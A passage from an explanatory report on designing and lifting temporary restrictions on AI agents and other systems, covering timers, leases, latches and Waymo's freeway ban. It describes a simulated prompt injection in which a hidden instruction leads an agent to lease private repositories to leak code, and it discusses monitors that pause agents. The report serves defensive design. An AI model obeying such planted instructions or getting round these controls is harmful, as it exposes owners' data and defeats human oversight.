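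If people do recover with practice, a weak fallback justifies extra care at the start of a restriction but doesn't justify ending it early. Frequent short restrictions might be worse for the water utility's operators than one long one. Like the Polish doctors, the operators would keep switching between working with and without the AI, and might never get back into practice.

### Software that relied on the component

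Other software may also depend on a component, sometimes without its operators knowing. At the utility, a maintenance program might read the agent's schedules to decide when crews can service each pump. With the agent off, the program would keep reading Saturday's schedule and send crews to pumps that are running.

The US military's removal of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, shows how hard it can be to take out a widely used component. The restriction came from a policy dispute, not a fault in the model. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that the dispute was about guardrails on military use of Anthropic's tools. On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using its products after a six-month phase-out. Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply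 chain risk* (2026) reports that Claude was already widely embedded in military and national security platforms. The government allowed six more months of use despite labelling the supplier a risk, which is some evidence of how much depended on Claude.

Circlo, a secondary source, adds that some analysis of large datasets went back to being done manually in Microsoft Excel, and that the defence contractor Palantir has to rebuild parts of Maven, its system for intelligence assessment and weapons coordination, with another company's AI. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* expected a slightly higher risk of errors early in the switch, because people would still be checking for the kinds of mistakes Claude made, while the replacement made different ones.

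These reports describe rework, slower work and an expected risk. None of them describes an accident or a failed operation that resulted from the removal, so the case is weak evidence of anything worse than expense and delay. The daily expense may also fall once Palantir has rebuilt its software around another model. But Palantir would then gain less from lifting the ban, and going back to Claude might mean rebuilding the software again.

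### Ways round the restriction

People who miss a restricted component may find another way to use it. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns, and economists used the sudden ban to study how people reacted.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared software developers in Italy with those in Austria and France, using public records of more than 8,000 GitHub users. Among Italian users affiliated with a company or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is, rose during the ban, as did Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky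 think output probably dipped because developers spent time getting round the block.

That explanation is plausible but not certain. Releases are rare, and the broader measures of developers' activity showed no significant change. Some developers may also have switched tools. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard remained available in Italy, and that guides to getting round the ban circulated online. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates a smaller drop in productivity, of 8.7 per cent, immediately after the ban. It also finds that searches for VPNs returned to their earlier level when the ban ended, which suggests that people had been looking for a way to reach ChatGPT. But the search figures cover everyone online in Italy, so they can't show how many developers used a VPN.

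In Italy the public was evading a regulator, whereas the Pentagon case is closer to employees evading their own managers. Air Force Times reports that some military users were delaying the removal of Claude, while others were preparing to return to it because they expected the dispute to end. They were resisting during a phase-out, when Claude was still allowed. Neither case involves staff secretly reconnecting a component that their employer had cut off after a fault, and there is little evidence on that.

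Workarounds reduce the harm a restriction prevents, and can reduce it to zero. Let w be the share of the component's use that continues unmonitored, and m the factor by which the lack of monitoring multiplies that use's hourly harm. An hour of restriction then prevents an expected harm of q·h·(1 − w·m) instead of q·h. If half the use continues unmonitored and does twice as much harm as a result, the restriction prevents no expected harm.

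An operator at the utility who misses the agent might paste the tank readings into a public chatbot and type the schedule it produces into the control system by hand. The security team would see nothing unusual on the network, and the operations manager would hear no complaints about the agent's absence. Both would conclude that the block was working well and caused little disruption.

### Restrictions lifted too soon

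Lifting a restriction earlier could have avoided some of these harms, but lifting one too early can also do harm. If all of GitHub's old rules had expired automatically, GitHub would have lost the ones that were still blocking a threat. A longer first training halt at OpenAI might have prevented the second, but only if staff had used the extra time to find the weakness that led to it.

San Francisco has examples of both errors. In the months before August 2023, city officials documented dozens of cases in which driverless cars stopped unexpectedly and got in the way of traffic, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. On 10 August, the state commission still allowed Waymo to run a commercial service citywide at all hours, with no limit on the number of cars. The city's transport and planning agencies asked the commission to reconsider,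 objecting that Waymo would not have to report data on these incidents. They also asked it to put the approval on hold, and filed a similar request about Waymo's competitor Cruise.

That October, a human-driven vehicle struck a pedestrian in the city, and a Cruise car then dragged her 20 feet and critically injured her. The commission suspended Cruise's permit (Occupy SF, *'Stuck and Confused' Waymo Robotaxis Snarl San Francisco Traffic During Massive Blackout*). Tighter limits on Cruise would have made the injury less likely because fewer of its cars would have been on the road. But this supports the city's case less than it seems to, because the city had complained mainly about cars that stood still when they should have moved, which is a different failure from dragging a pedestrian.

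The injury was worse than an error page on GitHub or a few days of slower programming in Italy. But keeping a restriction can also cause more than inconvenience. In December 2025, robotaxis that stood waiting for permission held up an ambulance.

The decision of August 2023 may also have contributed to the long queue that evening. By its own account, Waymo had not yet adapted its confirmation requests to its current scale. With no limit on fleet size, the company could add cars faster than it revised this precaution. A small fleet would have sent few requests during the power cut. Removing the precaution would have eliminated the requests even with a large fleet, but some cars would then have crossed dark junctions where the software was unsure. The queue grew long because the limit on fleet size had been lifted while the precaution, which suited only a smaller fleet, was still in force.

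## Restrictions that end by the clock

A timed restriction can end even if everyone has forgotten about it, but someone has to decide more than its length in advance. For example, if the water utility's monitor blocks the agent for 54 hours starting at 2 am on Saturday, the block ends at 8 am on Monday.

The 54 hours have to run from a definite event, such as the alarm or the moment the last pump controller stops accepting the agent's commands, which may be some minutes later. Some machine has to keep the time. If it is the monitoring server, and the server fails on Sunday, the block may never lapse. The utility also has to decide who may renew the block, for how long at a time and up to what total. When the block expires, the agent could get back its full login or only a read-only one. The system should record when the block began, who extended it and why, and whether it expired or a person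 ended it.

The best-documented designs come from computer networks, and most of them were built without AI in mind.

### A change that undoes itself

An engineer who reconfigures a router remotely can accidentally cut the connection needed to correct the mistake. *Network Configuration Protocol (NETCONF)* (Enns, 2011), an internet standard for managing network equipment, specifies a remedy called a confirmed commit. The engineer marks the change as needing confirmation. The device applies it and starts a timer, which runs for 600 seconds unless the engineer sets a different time. If a confirming message arrives before the timer runs out, the change stays. Otherwise the device returns to its earlier configuration.

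Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* explains that if a change blocks access, the automatic rollback restores it after the deadline. A locked-out engineer can't confirm the change, so a missing confirmation is a fairly good sign that something went wrong. The timer has to run on the device because a timer on the engineer's laptop couldn't trigger the rollback over a broken connection.

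The device also restores the old configuration if it reboots before the deadline or if the engineer's session drops. An engineer who expects to disconnect can attach a token to the change, and anyone with the token can confirm it from another session. The engineer can also cancel the change early, or send a further unconfirmed change, which resets the timer to 600 seconds. RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013) clarifies that the device reverses a series of unconfirmed changes by returning to the state before the first one, and that it can no longer reverse them automatically after a confirming commit.

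The device restores an entire configuration, so if a colleague changes something else during those ten minutes, the rollback can undo that change too. Enns therefore strongly recommends locking the configuration first.

Expiry can loosen or tighten control, depending on which change the engineer was trying out. If the utility's engineer commits a rule that cuts the agent off and then forgets to confirm it, the agent is back after ten minutes. If the engineer instead commits the return of an agent that was already cut off, the block comes back unless the engineer confirms the change. The second use is probably more valuable for AI components, because the restriction returns by default. The ten-minute default would be too short, though, because the agent writes schedules once an hour and might do nothing in that time. The supervisor would do better to allow three hours and look at three schedules.

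### An expiry time that nobody can leave out

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, divides its data centres in each region into separate zones. When one zone seems faulty, a customer can start a "zonal shift", which moves an application's traffic to the other zones. The shift restricts a site, which may contain no AI.

AWS's *StartZonalShift* requires the customer to supply the application, the zone to avoid, a comment and an expiry time. The initial expiry time can be at most 72 hours away. *Zonal shift in ARC* calls all such shifts "temporary mitigations" and sets the minimum length at one minute. Someone dealing with an outage therefore has to choose when the restriction will end before it can begin, which would have prevented GitHub's problem of emergency rules with no end date.

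The customer can cancel a shift early, and AWS's *Best practices for zonal shifts in ARC* recommends restoring the zone as soon as the problem is fixed. An application that normally runs in three zones has less protection against a second failure while it runs in two. The remaining zones also need enough spare capacity to carry the extra traffic. The release rule should count the reduced protection and the need for spare capacity against each hour of the restriction, even on days when nobody notices any harm.

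The customer can set a new expiry time whenever they like, and the documentation mentions no limit on how often. The 72-hour limit therefore restricts how long a shift can run without a new decision, but not its total length.

AWS should keep a fuller record of each shift. It marks shifts as active, expired or cancelled, so an investigator can tell whether a shift ran out or someone ended it. But the comment holds at most 128 characters, and each new comment overwrites the last. After the third extension, the reason for the original shift is lost unless the customer saved it elsewhere. A manager at the utility would need the old comments to notice that a supervisor had written "50 per cent, no change" four weeks in a row.

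When the time runs out, traffic goes back to the zone whether or not anyone has repaired it.

### Penalties that decay

A fixed-length restriction lasts as long for a first fault as for a tenth. Route flap damping, which internet engineers developed in the 1990s, restricts routes with worse records for longer.

Internet networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of addresses they can reach. A bad link can make a route vanish and reappear repeatedly, and routers elsewhere have to recalculate at every change, or "flap". In the early 1990s the load was heavy enough to make some routers fail, which caused more flaps. Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan (1998), in *BGP Route Flap Damping*, rejected the simplest cure, a fixed delay on every change, because a delay long enough to stop the flapping (tens of minutes to hours) would also hold up routes that had never caused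 trouble.

Their method keeps a penalty score for each route. Every flap adds to the score, and the score decays exponentially in between. If it passes a cutoff, the router stops using the route. Once it has fallen below a lower level, the reuse threshold, the router uses the route again. With a starting penalty P, a reuse threshold R and a half-life H, the route stays out of use for

t = H·log₂(P/R)

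With a half-life of 15 minutes, a penalty of 3,000 falls to 1,500 after 15 minutes and to 750 after 30. If the reuse threshold is 750, the router then releases the route. If the route flaps again after 20 minutes, when the penalty has fallen to about 1,190, another 1,000 points raise it to about 2,190 and delay the release until about 43 minutes after the start. Most equipment also limits how long a route can be suppressed, typically to an hour, however often it has flapped.

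The extension works because the router still receives updates about a route it has stopped using. An AI agent with no login produces no such updates, so its penalty would decay over time whatever was wrong with it, like a plain timer. If the utility gave the agent read-only access instead, the agent would keep proposing schedules, and each bad proposal could add to its penalty.

Decay also means that faults spaced far enough apart never trigger a restriction. Villamizar and colleagues describe a route that flaps every ten minutes when the penalty's half-life is also ten minutes. If each flap adds one point, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which stays below 2, so a router with a cutoff of 2 never suppresses the route. A utility that scored its agent this way would have to choose a half-life much longer than the gap between the faults it wanted to catch.

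The more serious problem was that damping also suppressed sound routes. In *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence*, Mao, Govindan and colleagues (2002) showed that a route that disappeared only once and then came back could stay suppressed for up to an hour under the settings operators recommended at the time. When a route disappears, neighbouring routers try one alternative path after another and announce each to their own neighbours. In an example with five interconnected routers, an observer outside the group receives three announcements and then a withdrawal. At 500 points for each announcement and 1,000 for the withdrawal, the penalty comes to nearly 2,500, above Cisco's default cutoff of 2,000. Mao and colleagues reproduced the effect on real Cisco and Juniper routers in a four-router test network. Pei, Massey and Zhang later found in simulations that damping worked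 as intended only when routes flapped persistently, and that it delayed recovery after a few flaps.

The routers had counted one event as several. The utility's monitor may have done the same that Saturday, if a single network fault made the agent retry and so caused all forty schedule changes.

Mao and colleagues proposed ignoring the pattern of changes that a search for alternative paths typically produces, and this cured the problem in every network layout they studied. Operators went another way. According to RIPE, a forum of network operators, its 2006 advice was to turn damping off because it did more harm than good. Its later advice was to use damping with a much higher cutoff. The evidence came from a week of measurements in 2010, which Pelsser, Bush and colleagues (2014), in *Making Route Flap Damping Usable*, summarise:

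| Cutoff | Share of address blocks suppressed | Reduction in routing updates |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 13.2% | 47% |
| 4,000 | 3.4% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 1.3% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 0.2% | 11% |

Raising the cutoff from 2,000 to 6,000 gave up more than half of the benefit but spared 90 per cent of the address blocks that the routers would otherwise have suppressed. The higher cutoff is worthwhile if most of those blocks were sound, as Pelsser and colleagues believe. Only 3 per cent of address blocks caused 36 per cent of the messages, so a high cutoff still catches the blocks that cause the most messages. Pelsser and colleagues recommend a cutoff of at least 6,000, or 12,000 for cautious operators. They also suggest a test mode in which a router calculates penalties without suppressing anything. A company could test an automatic restriction on an AI component in the same way.

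But they advised manufacturers to keep the old defaults, to avoid disrupting networks that relied on them. Six years later, Gray, Mosig and colleagues (2020), in *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping*, found that at least 9 per cent of the networks they measured used damping, most of them with the outdated defaults. A half-hour restriction can therefore depend on a setting that nobody has revisited in years.

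Pelsser and colleagues also mention a well-known attack in which someone fakes route flaps so that routers suppress a victim's addresses. Any automatic trigger can be abused this way. A competitor or prankster who can make an AI component look faulty can get it switched off, though a time limit at least forces them to repeat the attack to keep it off.

### Leases on an agent's extra permissions

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes applying time limits directly to AI agents. An agent would hold a small baseline of permissions and borrow others when a task needs them, within limits its owner has set. A separate program, called the issuer, would hand out temporary credentials and keep track of the time.

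The longest lease is 60 minutes divided by the weight of the permission. Reading has a weight of 1 and writing a weight of 3, so the agent can borrow read access for up to 60 minutes and write access for up to 20. The agent can return a permission early, and has a reason to, because borrowed permissions use up a budget that refills slowly. They use it up faster if they are powerful, if the agent has made many recent requests, or if it is close to holding a combination that the organisation forbids. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer takes back everything the agent has borrowed. The issuer doesn't need the agent's cooperation to do this, so an agent under an attacker's influence can't keep its access by ignoring the deadline.

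When a block expires, the restriction ends, but when a lease expires, as with other expiring permissions, the agent falls back to its baseline. *AI-Paging* (Chraiti and Saimler, 2026) applies the same default to traffic, and its network sends requests to an AI model only while a lease is valid.

Parkinson and colleagues have not tested their design on real agents. They ran a short simulation with settings chosen to make the behaviour visible, and they warn against reading it as an empirical result. In one simulated task, a coding agent repairs a program. It borrows read access for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, then read and write access for another six minutes at 14 units a minute, and returns both when it has finished, for a total of 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240 units. But the simulated agent saves units because it is scripted to, and it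 is not known whether a real agent would respond to prices.

In another task, a public comment contains a hidden malicious instruction for the agent to collect the owner's private code and publish it. The agent takes out one-hour leases on read access to eight private code repositories, one a minute, and each request uses more of the budget than the last. About ten minutes after the eighth lease begins, the budget runs out and the issuer cancels all eight, 42 to 49 minutes before they would have expired.

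A different rule prevented the theft by barring any agent that has read both untrusted text and private data from publishing anything for the rest of its session, even after it has given back its access to the data. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a leak can take seconds, so a 20-minute lease is far too long to prevent one. They would forbid permissions whose misuse can't be undone, or require approval for each use.

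The budget creates a new weakness, because an attacker who can't steal anything can still use up the budget and leave the agent unable to work.

### Clocks that disagree and timers that die

A restriction often ends on two machines, and they may not end it at the same time. Suppose that while the agent is off, the program that runs the old timetable has the right to control the pumps for 48 hours, and a gateway blocks the agent for the same period. If the program's clock runs slow, or the gateway's runs fast, the program and the agent will both control the pumps for a while and may give them conflicting orders.

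Trencséni (2026), in *PaxosLease Revisited*, gives the condition that prevents this. PaxosLease is a protocol in which a group of computers grants one machine exclusive control of something for a limited time. Let D_P be the time for which the holder may act, D_A the time for which each computer that granted the lease refuses everyone else, and ρ the largest fraction by which any clock runs fast or slow. Then

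D_P(1 + ρ) ≤ D_A(1 − ρ)

The holder must stop before anyone else can start, even if the holder's clock runs as slow, and the other clocks as fast, as the limits allow. If the utility's clocks are accurate to 0.1 per cent and the timetable program has a 48-hour lease, the gateway should refuse the agent for 48 hours plus nearly six minutes. For a 20-minute lease, the margin is about two and a half seconds.

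Each machine only measures a duration, and the holder starts counting no later than the others, so their clocks don't have to show the same time. This is a reason to write "54 hours" into a block instead of "until eight on Monday", which fails if a machine has the wrong date.

A restart is harder to handle than a slow clock. The computers that grant PaxosLease leases keep them only in memory, so one that crashes loses its record of them. Trencséni's rule is that a restarted computer must refuse all lease requests until any lease it may have granted before the crash has expired. In a computer-checked model, a waiting period one unit too short let two machines hold the lease at once. Trencséni also found that the protocol as published in 2012 could allow two holders, for instance after a single restart during a renewal. Two open-source systems had already implemented it, and nobody had model-checked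 either the description or the code.

NETCONF handles a restart more simply, by ending the trial and restoring the old configuration. Both approaches fall back on whatever the designer thought safer. A monitoring server that has lost its record of which agents it blocked could likewise block every agent for as long as the longest block it ever issues. That would be safe, but it would penalise sound agents for a server fault. A better solution may be to write the end time into the block itself and have each controller check it whenever the agent makes a request. Then no program has to run at the end time to lift the block, although the controllers need the current date.

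### Renewals by machine

Supervisors can renew a restriction without thinking, and software can renew it automatically, with no signature required. A script that resets a NETCONF timer every nine minutes, or extends a zonal shift every two days, makes a temporary restriction permanent.

Automatic renewal suits some leases. Trencséni explains that leases expire so that a crashed machine can't hold up the rest of the system. Renewal then only has to show that the holder is still running, which a program can do better than a person. Even so, PaxosLease treats each renewal as a new application, which a majority of the other computers must approve. Renewing the block on the utility's agent should require showing that the block is still justified, which a script can't do just by running.

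One remedy is to make each renewal harder to get than the last. In the design by Parkinson and colleagues, every recent request makes the next one harder to get, and in their example this added difficulty halves every 30 minutes. If an agent keeps borrowing the same permission across tasks, the owner receives a proposal to make it permanent. The owner may refuse, since frequent use doesn't show that permanent access is safe. The utility could treat its block similarly. The first renewal might need only the shift supervisor's approval, but the third would go to the operations manager with a proposal either to retire the agent or to bring it back.

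### Many restrictions ending at once

If one event triggers many restrictions of equal length, they all end together. For example, a network fault might make the agents at 200 pumping stations look suspicious in the same minute, so each gets a one-hour block. An hour later, all 200 request tank readings and write new schedules at once. That surge could look suspicious too and trigger the blocks again. Adding a few random minutes to each block would spread out the returns, much as PaxosLease systems use random delays to stop two machines from repeatedly interrupting each other's requests.

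US regulators have tried timed release on a large scale in the stock market. In June 2010 the SEC, which regulates US securities markets, approved a pilot scheme that paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved sharply within a five-minute window. In May 2012 it approved a newer mechanism, Limit Up-Limit Down, which prevents trades in a stock after a large and sudden price move. The restriction applies to the security, so it covers every trader, including automated systems. A short pause makes sense if the sudden move comes from a mistake or a momentary shortage of buyers, because it gives traders time to work out what the stock is worth.

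Trading pauses that end after a set time faced a hard test on Monday, 24 August 2015, when worries about the Chinese economy had set off a worldwide sell-off. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) records that the most heavily traded US fund, which tracks the S&P 500 share index, had fallen more than 5 per cent below Friday's close before regular trading opened at 9:30 am. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 trading halts that day in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that investors buy and sell like shares. On those figures, many of the products must have been paused again after an earlier pause ran out.

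A fund of this kind is worth as much as the shares it holds. But according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, nearly half of the securities that the funds held did not start trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, because of other safeguards against a crash. Those safeguards left traders without the share prices they needed to value the funds, and the funds' prices fell fast enough to set off the pauses. This can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks Nasdaq shares rather than New York ones was also extremely volatile.

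Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the funds' pauses to a surge in trading and the withdrawal of traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell. Funds that usually moved with the S&P 500 were more likely to be paused, as one would expect if a single shock hit many similar products with similar limits. Such a shock can cause seemingly independent pauses to start, and therefore end, in clusters.

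A five-minute pause works if the cause has usually passed within five minutes. That morning, traders could return from a pause to find that many of the underlying shares still had no price and there were still few buyers. For those funds, a pause that lasted until most of the underlying shares were trading might have worked better than any fixed time. Nobody can test this now, and some of the funds might have fallen further without the pauses.

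The exchanges also differed in when and how they responded, which made the problems worse, according to Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016). Katten, a law firm, notes that the SEC's staff examined the lack of a uniform approach. About a year later, the exchanges were working together to align their halts. Common rules reduce the risk that a security is paused in one place and trading in another, a problem similar to two clocks disagreeing. But they don't by themselves stop a fund from resuming trading after five minutes under the same conditions that halted it.

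## Restrictions that hold until evidence is given

Some of the funds that exchanges paused in August 2015 might have done better if the pause had lasted until their underlying shares were trading. Such a pause would have been a latch, which releases when a condition is met instead of at a set time. Factories have used latches on dangerous machines for decades, mostly without AI.

### Manual reset

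A welding robot's cell may have a light curtain, a row of beams across the entrance. If a worker walks in and breaks a beam, the robot stops. Once the worker is past the beams, the curtain is clear again, but a robot that restarted then could crush the worker inside.

ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, deals with this danger through manual reset. The stop stays in force until someone deliberately operates a separate reset control. The control has to be outside the danger zone, in a place with a good view of it, so that whoever presses the button can check that nobody is inside. The reset must work only when all the safeguards are working, and the machine must not move until it gets a separate start command. Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop button likewise stays engaged until someone releases it by hand, and releasing it only makes a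 restart possible.

An automatic restart can still be acceptable if the end of the alarm shows that the danger has ended. For example, when an opening is so small that a worker can only reach an arm through it, the arm must be out if nothing is blocking the light curtain.

The water utility's monitor counts schedule changes, and the count fell to zero as soon as the monitor revoked the agent's login. A rule that restored the login once the count was normal would have let the agent back within a minute, whatever was wrong with it. The utility could also use a two-step restart. Releasing the block would give the agent a read-only login, and write access would need a separate command, which the system would reject if the monitor was down.

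### When a latch is the better choice

A latch suits faults that last until someone repairs them, and cases where a wrong release could kill someone. If the utility puts the harm at $100,000 an hour, the release rule keeps its agent restricted until the chance of a live hazard falls below 5 per cent. If the agent could poison the water, and the utility put the harm at $10 million an hour, the threshold would be 0.05 per cent. A one-in-2,000 chance that the fault is lasting would then rule out automatic expiry, and no operator can exclude a chance that small overnight.

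An unknown cause is also a reason for a latch, because the operator can't tell whether the fault is temporary. But when most alarms are false, a latch mostly holds up sound agents. Of every 100 agents that the utility's monitor cut off, about 91 would be sound, and all of them would wait for somebody to look at the logs. Latching on such weak evidence is practical for the utility only if an engineer starts checking within hours and can release the easy cases immediately, for example when the network log shows an outage in the same minute as the forty changes.

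### Keeping a latch from becoming permanent

A latch is reversible, but it stays in place if everyone forgets about it, so it needs an owner, a release condition and a review date.

The US workplace rules on lockout, the practice of locking a machine's power off during repairs, handle ownership well. Workers put their own locks on the power switch, and normally only the worker who fitted a lock may remove it. If that worker has gone home, the employer can remove the lock, but only under a written procedure that requires checking that the worker is not on site, trying to contact them, and making sure they know the lock is gone before they start their next shift. The utility had neither a named owner nor a procedure for the owner's absence when its only administrator left.

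A release condition should be something that two people who disagree about the agent could both check. "When the agent is safe" is too vague for that. A better condition is "when the vendor has reproduced the forty changes and the repaired version does not make them", which also makes the vendor's next step clear. If nobody can find the cause of the changes, the condition has to be a test of the agent's behaviour instead, which is usually slower.

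If a review is missed, the block should stay in place and the decision should pass to someone more senior. Releasing the agent because a manager missed a meeting would let the block expire with time instead of holding until evidence is given. At the review, the owner could release the agent, retire it, or set a new review date and give a reason. If the same reason is given at several reviews, the condition for release may be impossible to meet.

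### No record in the barred activity

A restricted component stops producing the evidence that could justify lifting the restriction. A robotaxi barred from freeways has no freeway incidents, but that doesn't show how it would drive on them. The latest evidence about its freeway driving is still the bad evidence that led to the restriction, even as that evidence ages.

Simulation is the easiest way to get more evidence. The utility's engineers could feed the agent Saturday's tank readings and break its network connection at the same moment. If the forty changes appear again, the engineers have probably found the cause, and they can run a repaired version through the same failure thousands of times without affecting the real pumps. But a simulation contains only what its builders thought to include, so a simulated work zone has cones only where an engineer expected them.

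A read-only trial exposes the agent to real conditions, but its decisions don't affect them. After a few hours, the tank levels reflect the old timetable instead of the agent's proposed schedules, so a slow error that would have built up over a day may not appear.

A supervised trial gives the component real authority while a person stands ready to take over. This produces better evidence, but after every takeover the tester has to judge what would have happened without it. Supervisors also get tired, particularly when the component is almost always right.

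As the first step of a staged return, the utility might let the agent control a tenth of the pumps for a week. That limits the harm to roughly a tenth, but the agent still writes a schedule every hour, so the engineers have as many to check as before. They would miss a fault that appears only when the agent controls all the pumps together, so there is reason to keep testing at each step.

OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks, then restored access in stages. Staff turned the failures they had seen into tests, and found that a model that did better on them also behaved more safely in real use. They also added a monitor that follows a whole session, can pause it and alerts the user. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the first version of the controls was deliberately conservative, and that OpenAI later tuned it to interrupt less often. The company had seen no serious attempts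 to get round the safeguards in the several weeks since limited use resumed.

### Circuit breakers in software

Programmers have automated a simple form of this test with the circuit breaker, a small program that sits between an application and a service it calls. Its state names come from electrical engineering, where a closed circuit lets current flow.

In the closed state, the breaker lets calls through and counts failures. After a set number, say five in a row, it switches to the open state and rejects every call immediately, which spares the application a long wait and gives the service time to recover. After perhaps 30 seconds, it switches to the half-open state and lets a few trial calls through. It closes again if they succeed, but if one fails, it reopens and the wait starts over.

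When the timer runs out, a test runs, and the restriction ends only if the test succeeds. This solves the problem the funds had in 2015, when five minutes passed and nothing had improved. It also limits the damage from a premature attempt to a few calls.

An ordinary circuit breaker detects when a service doesn't respond. A faulty AI model usually responds promptly but wrongly, so the trial calls need a check on the content of the reply. Many trial calls are also needed, because a model that gets one answer in ten wrong has a 59 per cent chance of passing five in a row (0.9⁵).

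### The rule of three

How much a clean record proves depends on its length. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which so clean a record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

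p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper confidence limit of 1 per cent on the component's failure rate. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. The rule also doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the true rate is within the limit, since that probability would also depend on what people knew about the component beforehand.

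One release condition for the utility's agent was that it produce seven days of hourly read-only schedules, 168 in total, with no pump outside its limits. The last column of the table gives the chance that an agent with a fault in one hour out of 1,000 would still pass.

| Clean hourly schedules | Upper limit on fault rate | Chance that the faulty agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 24 (1 day) | 12% | 98% |
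| 168 (7 days) | 1.8% | 85% |
| 720 (30 days) | 0.4% | 49% |
| 3,000 (125 days) | 0.1% | 5% |

A week of clean schedules would therefore rule out daily failures but would be only weak evidence against failures every six weeks. For rare faults, reproducing the cause is much more useful than waiting. A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the agent needs nearly 60 per cent more trials to reach the same limit.

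The same arithmetic applies to miles. US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a robotaxi company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars have a lower death rate. Waymo's cars had driven 170 million miles by June 2026, according to *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026). Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper limit on their death rate would be about 1.8 per 100 million miles. Injury crashes are much more common, so they give a usable comparison sooner.

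But miles are often the wrong thing to count. If a company wants to know whether its cars stay out of closed freeway lanes, each encounter with a closed lane is a trial, and miles without one add no evidence. If a car meets one closure every 2,000 freeway miles, a million miles without a failure contain only 500 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.6 per cent of closures. A fleet that meets 100 closures a day could then still drive into one about every two days.

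The trials may not be independent either. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same cones, so 500 encounters at 50 sites may provide little more evidence than 50 independent trials, which would put the limit near 6 per cent. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts with every software update that changes how the car handles closures.

### Waymo's freeway ban

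Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and has since had to stop them twice. Jacobs, in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*, describes the early events using the company's recall report. An incident on 11 April 2026 led Waymo to review how its software handled closures. Five similar incidents followed in Phoenix on 19 April, and on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. A Waymo safety committee had limited freeway driving in the affected situations shortly after the April incidents, so the company may already have tried a narrower restriction before 18 May.

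In May, Waymo paused freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. In June it recalled 3,871 cars for a software update. Cars may have entered work zones because the software failed to recognise them or gave priority to avoiding another hazard, according to the recall notice quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The update was meant to improve how cars detect work zones, recognise when they are already inside one, and respond.

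Waymo's freeway rides resumed in late July, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways from 11 November, whether they were testing or carrying passengers. The order became public on 17 November. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in all its markets on the same day as the order, without saying for how long.

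On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The other concerns officers who direct traffic by hand at intersections, and Waymo had finished the update for it on 6 November.

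Curry reported in June that the cars would stay off freeways until Waymo had deployed the update. It is easy to check that a repair has been installed, but that doesn't show that the repair works. Waymo presumably tested the new software, perhaps extensively, before the cars went back. The published accounts of the recall describe what the update was meant to do but give no test results, so outsiders can't apply the rule of three or any other standard to the July decision to lift the restriction.

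Another Waymo recall shows the same gap. Late in 2025 the company updated its software to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations federal investigators are now examining happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

The recurrence shows that the July repair was incomplete, though it may have had some effect. The June recall covered 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, on the car site AutoSpies, cites the November filing and lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, a total of 11 in 40 days. The two counts are similar, but Waymo may have been driving many more freeway miles by the autumn, in which case the rate per mile fell. The November recall describes the fault as entering and continuing in a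 closed lane under unusual circumstances, so it may be partly a different fault.

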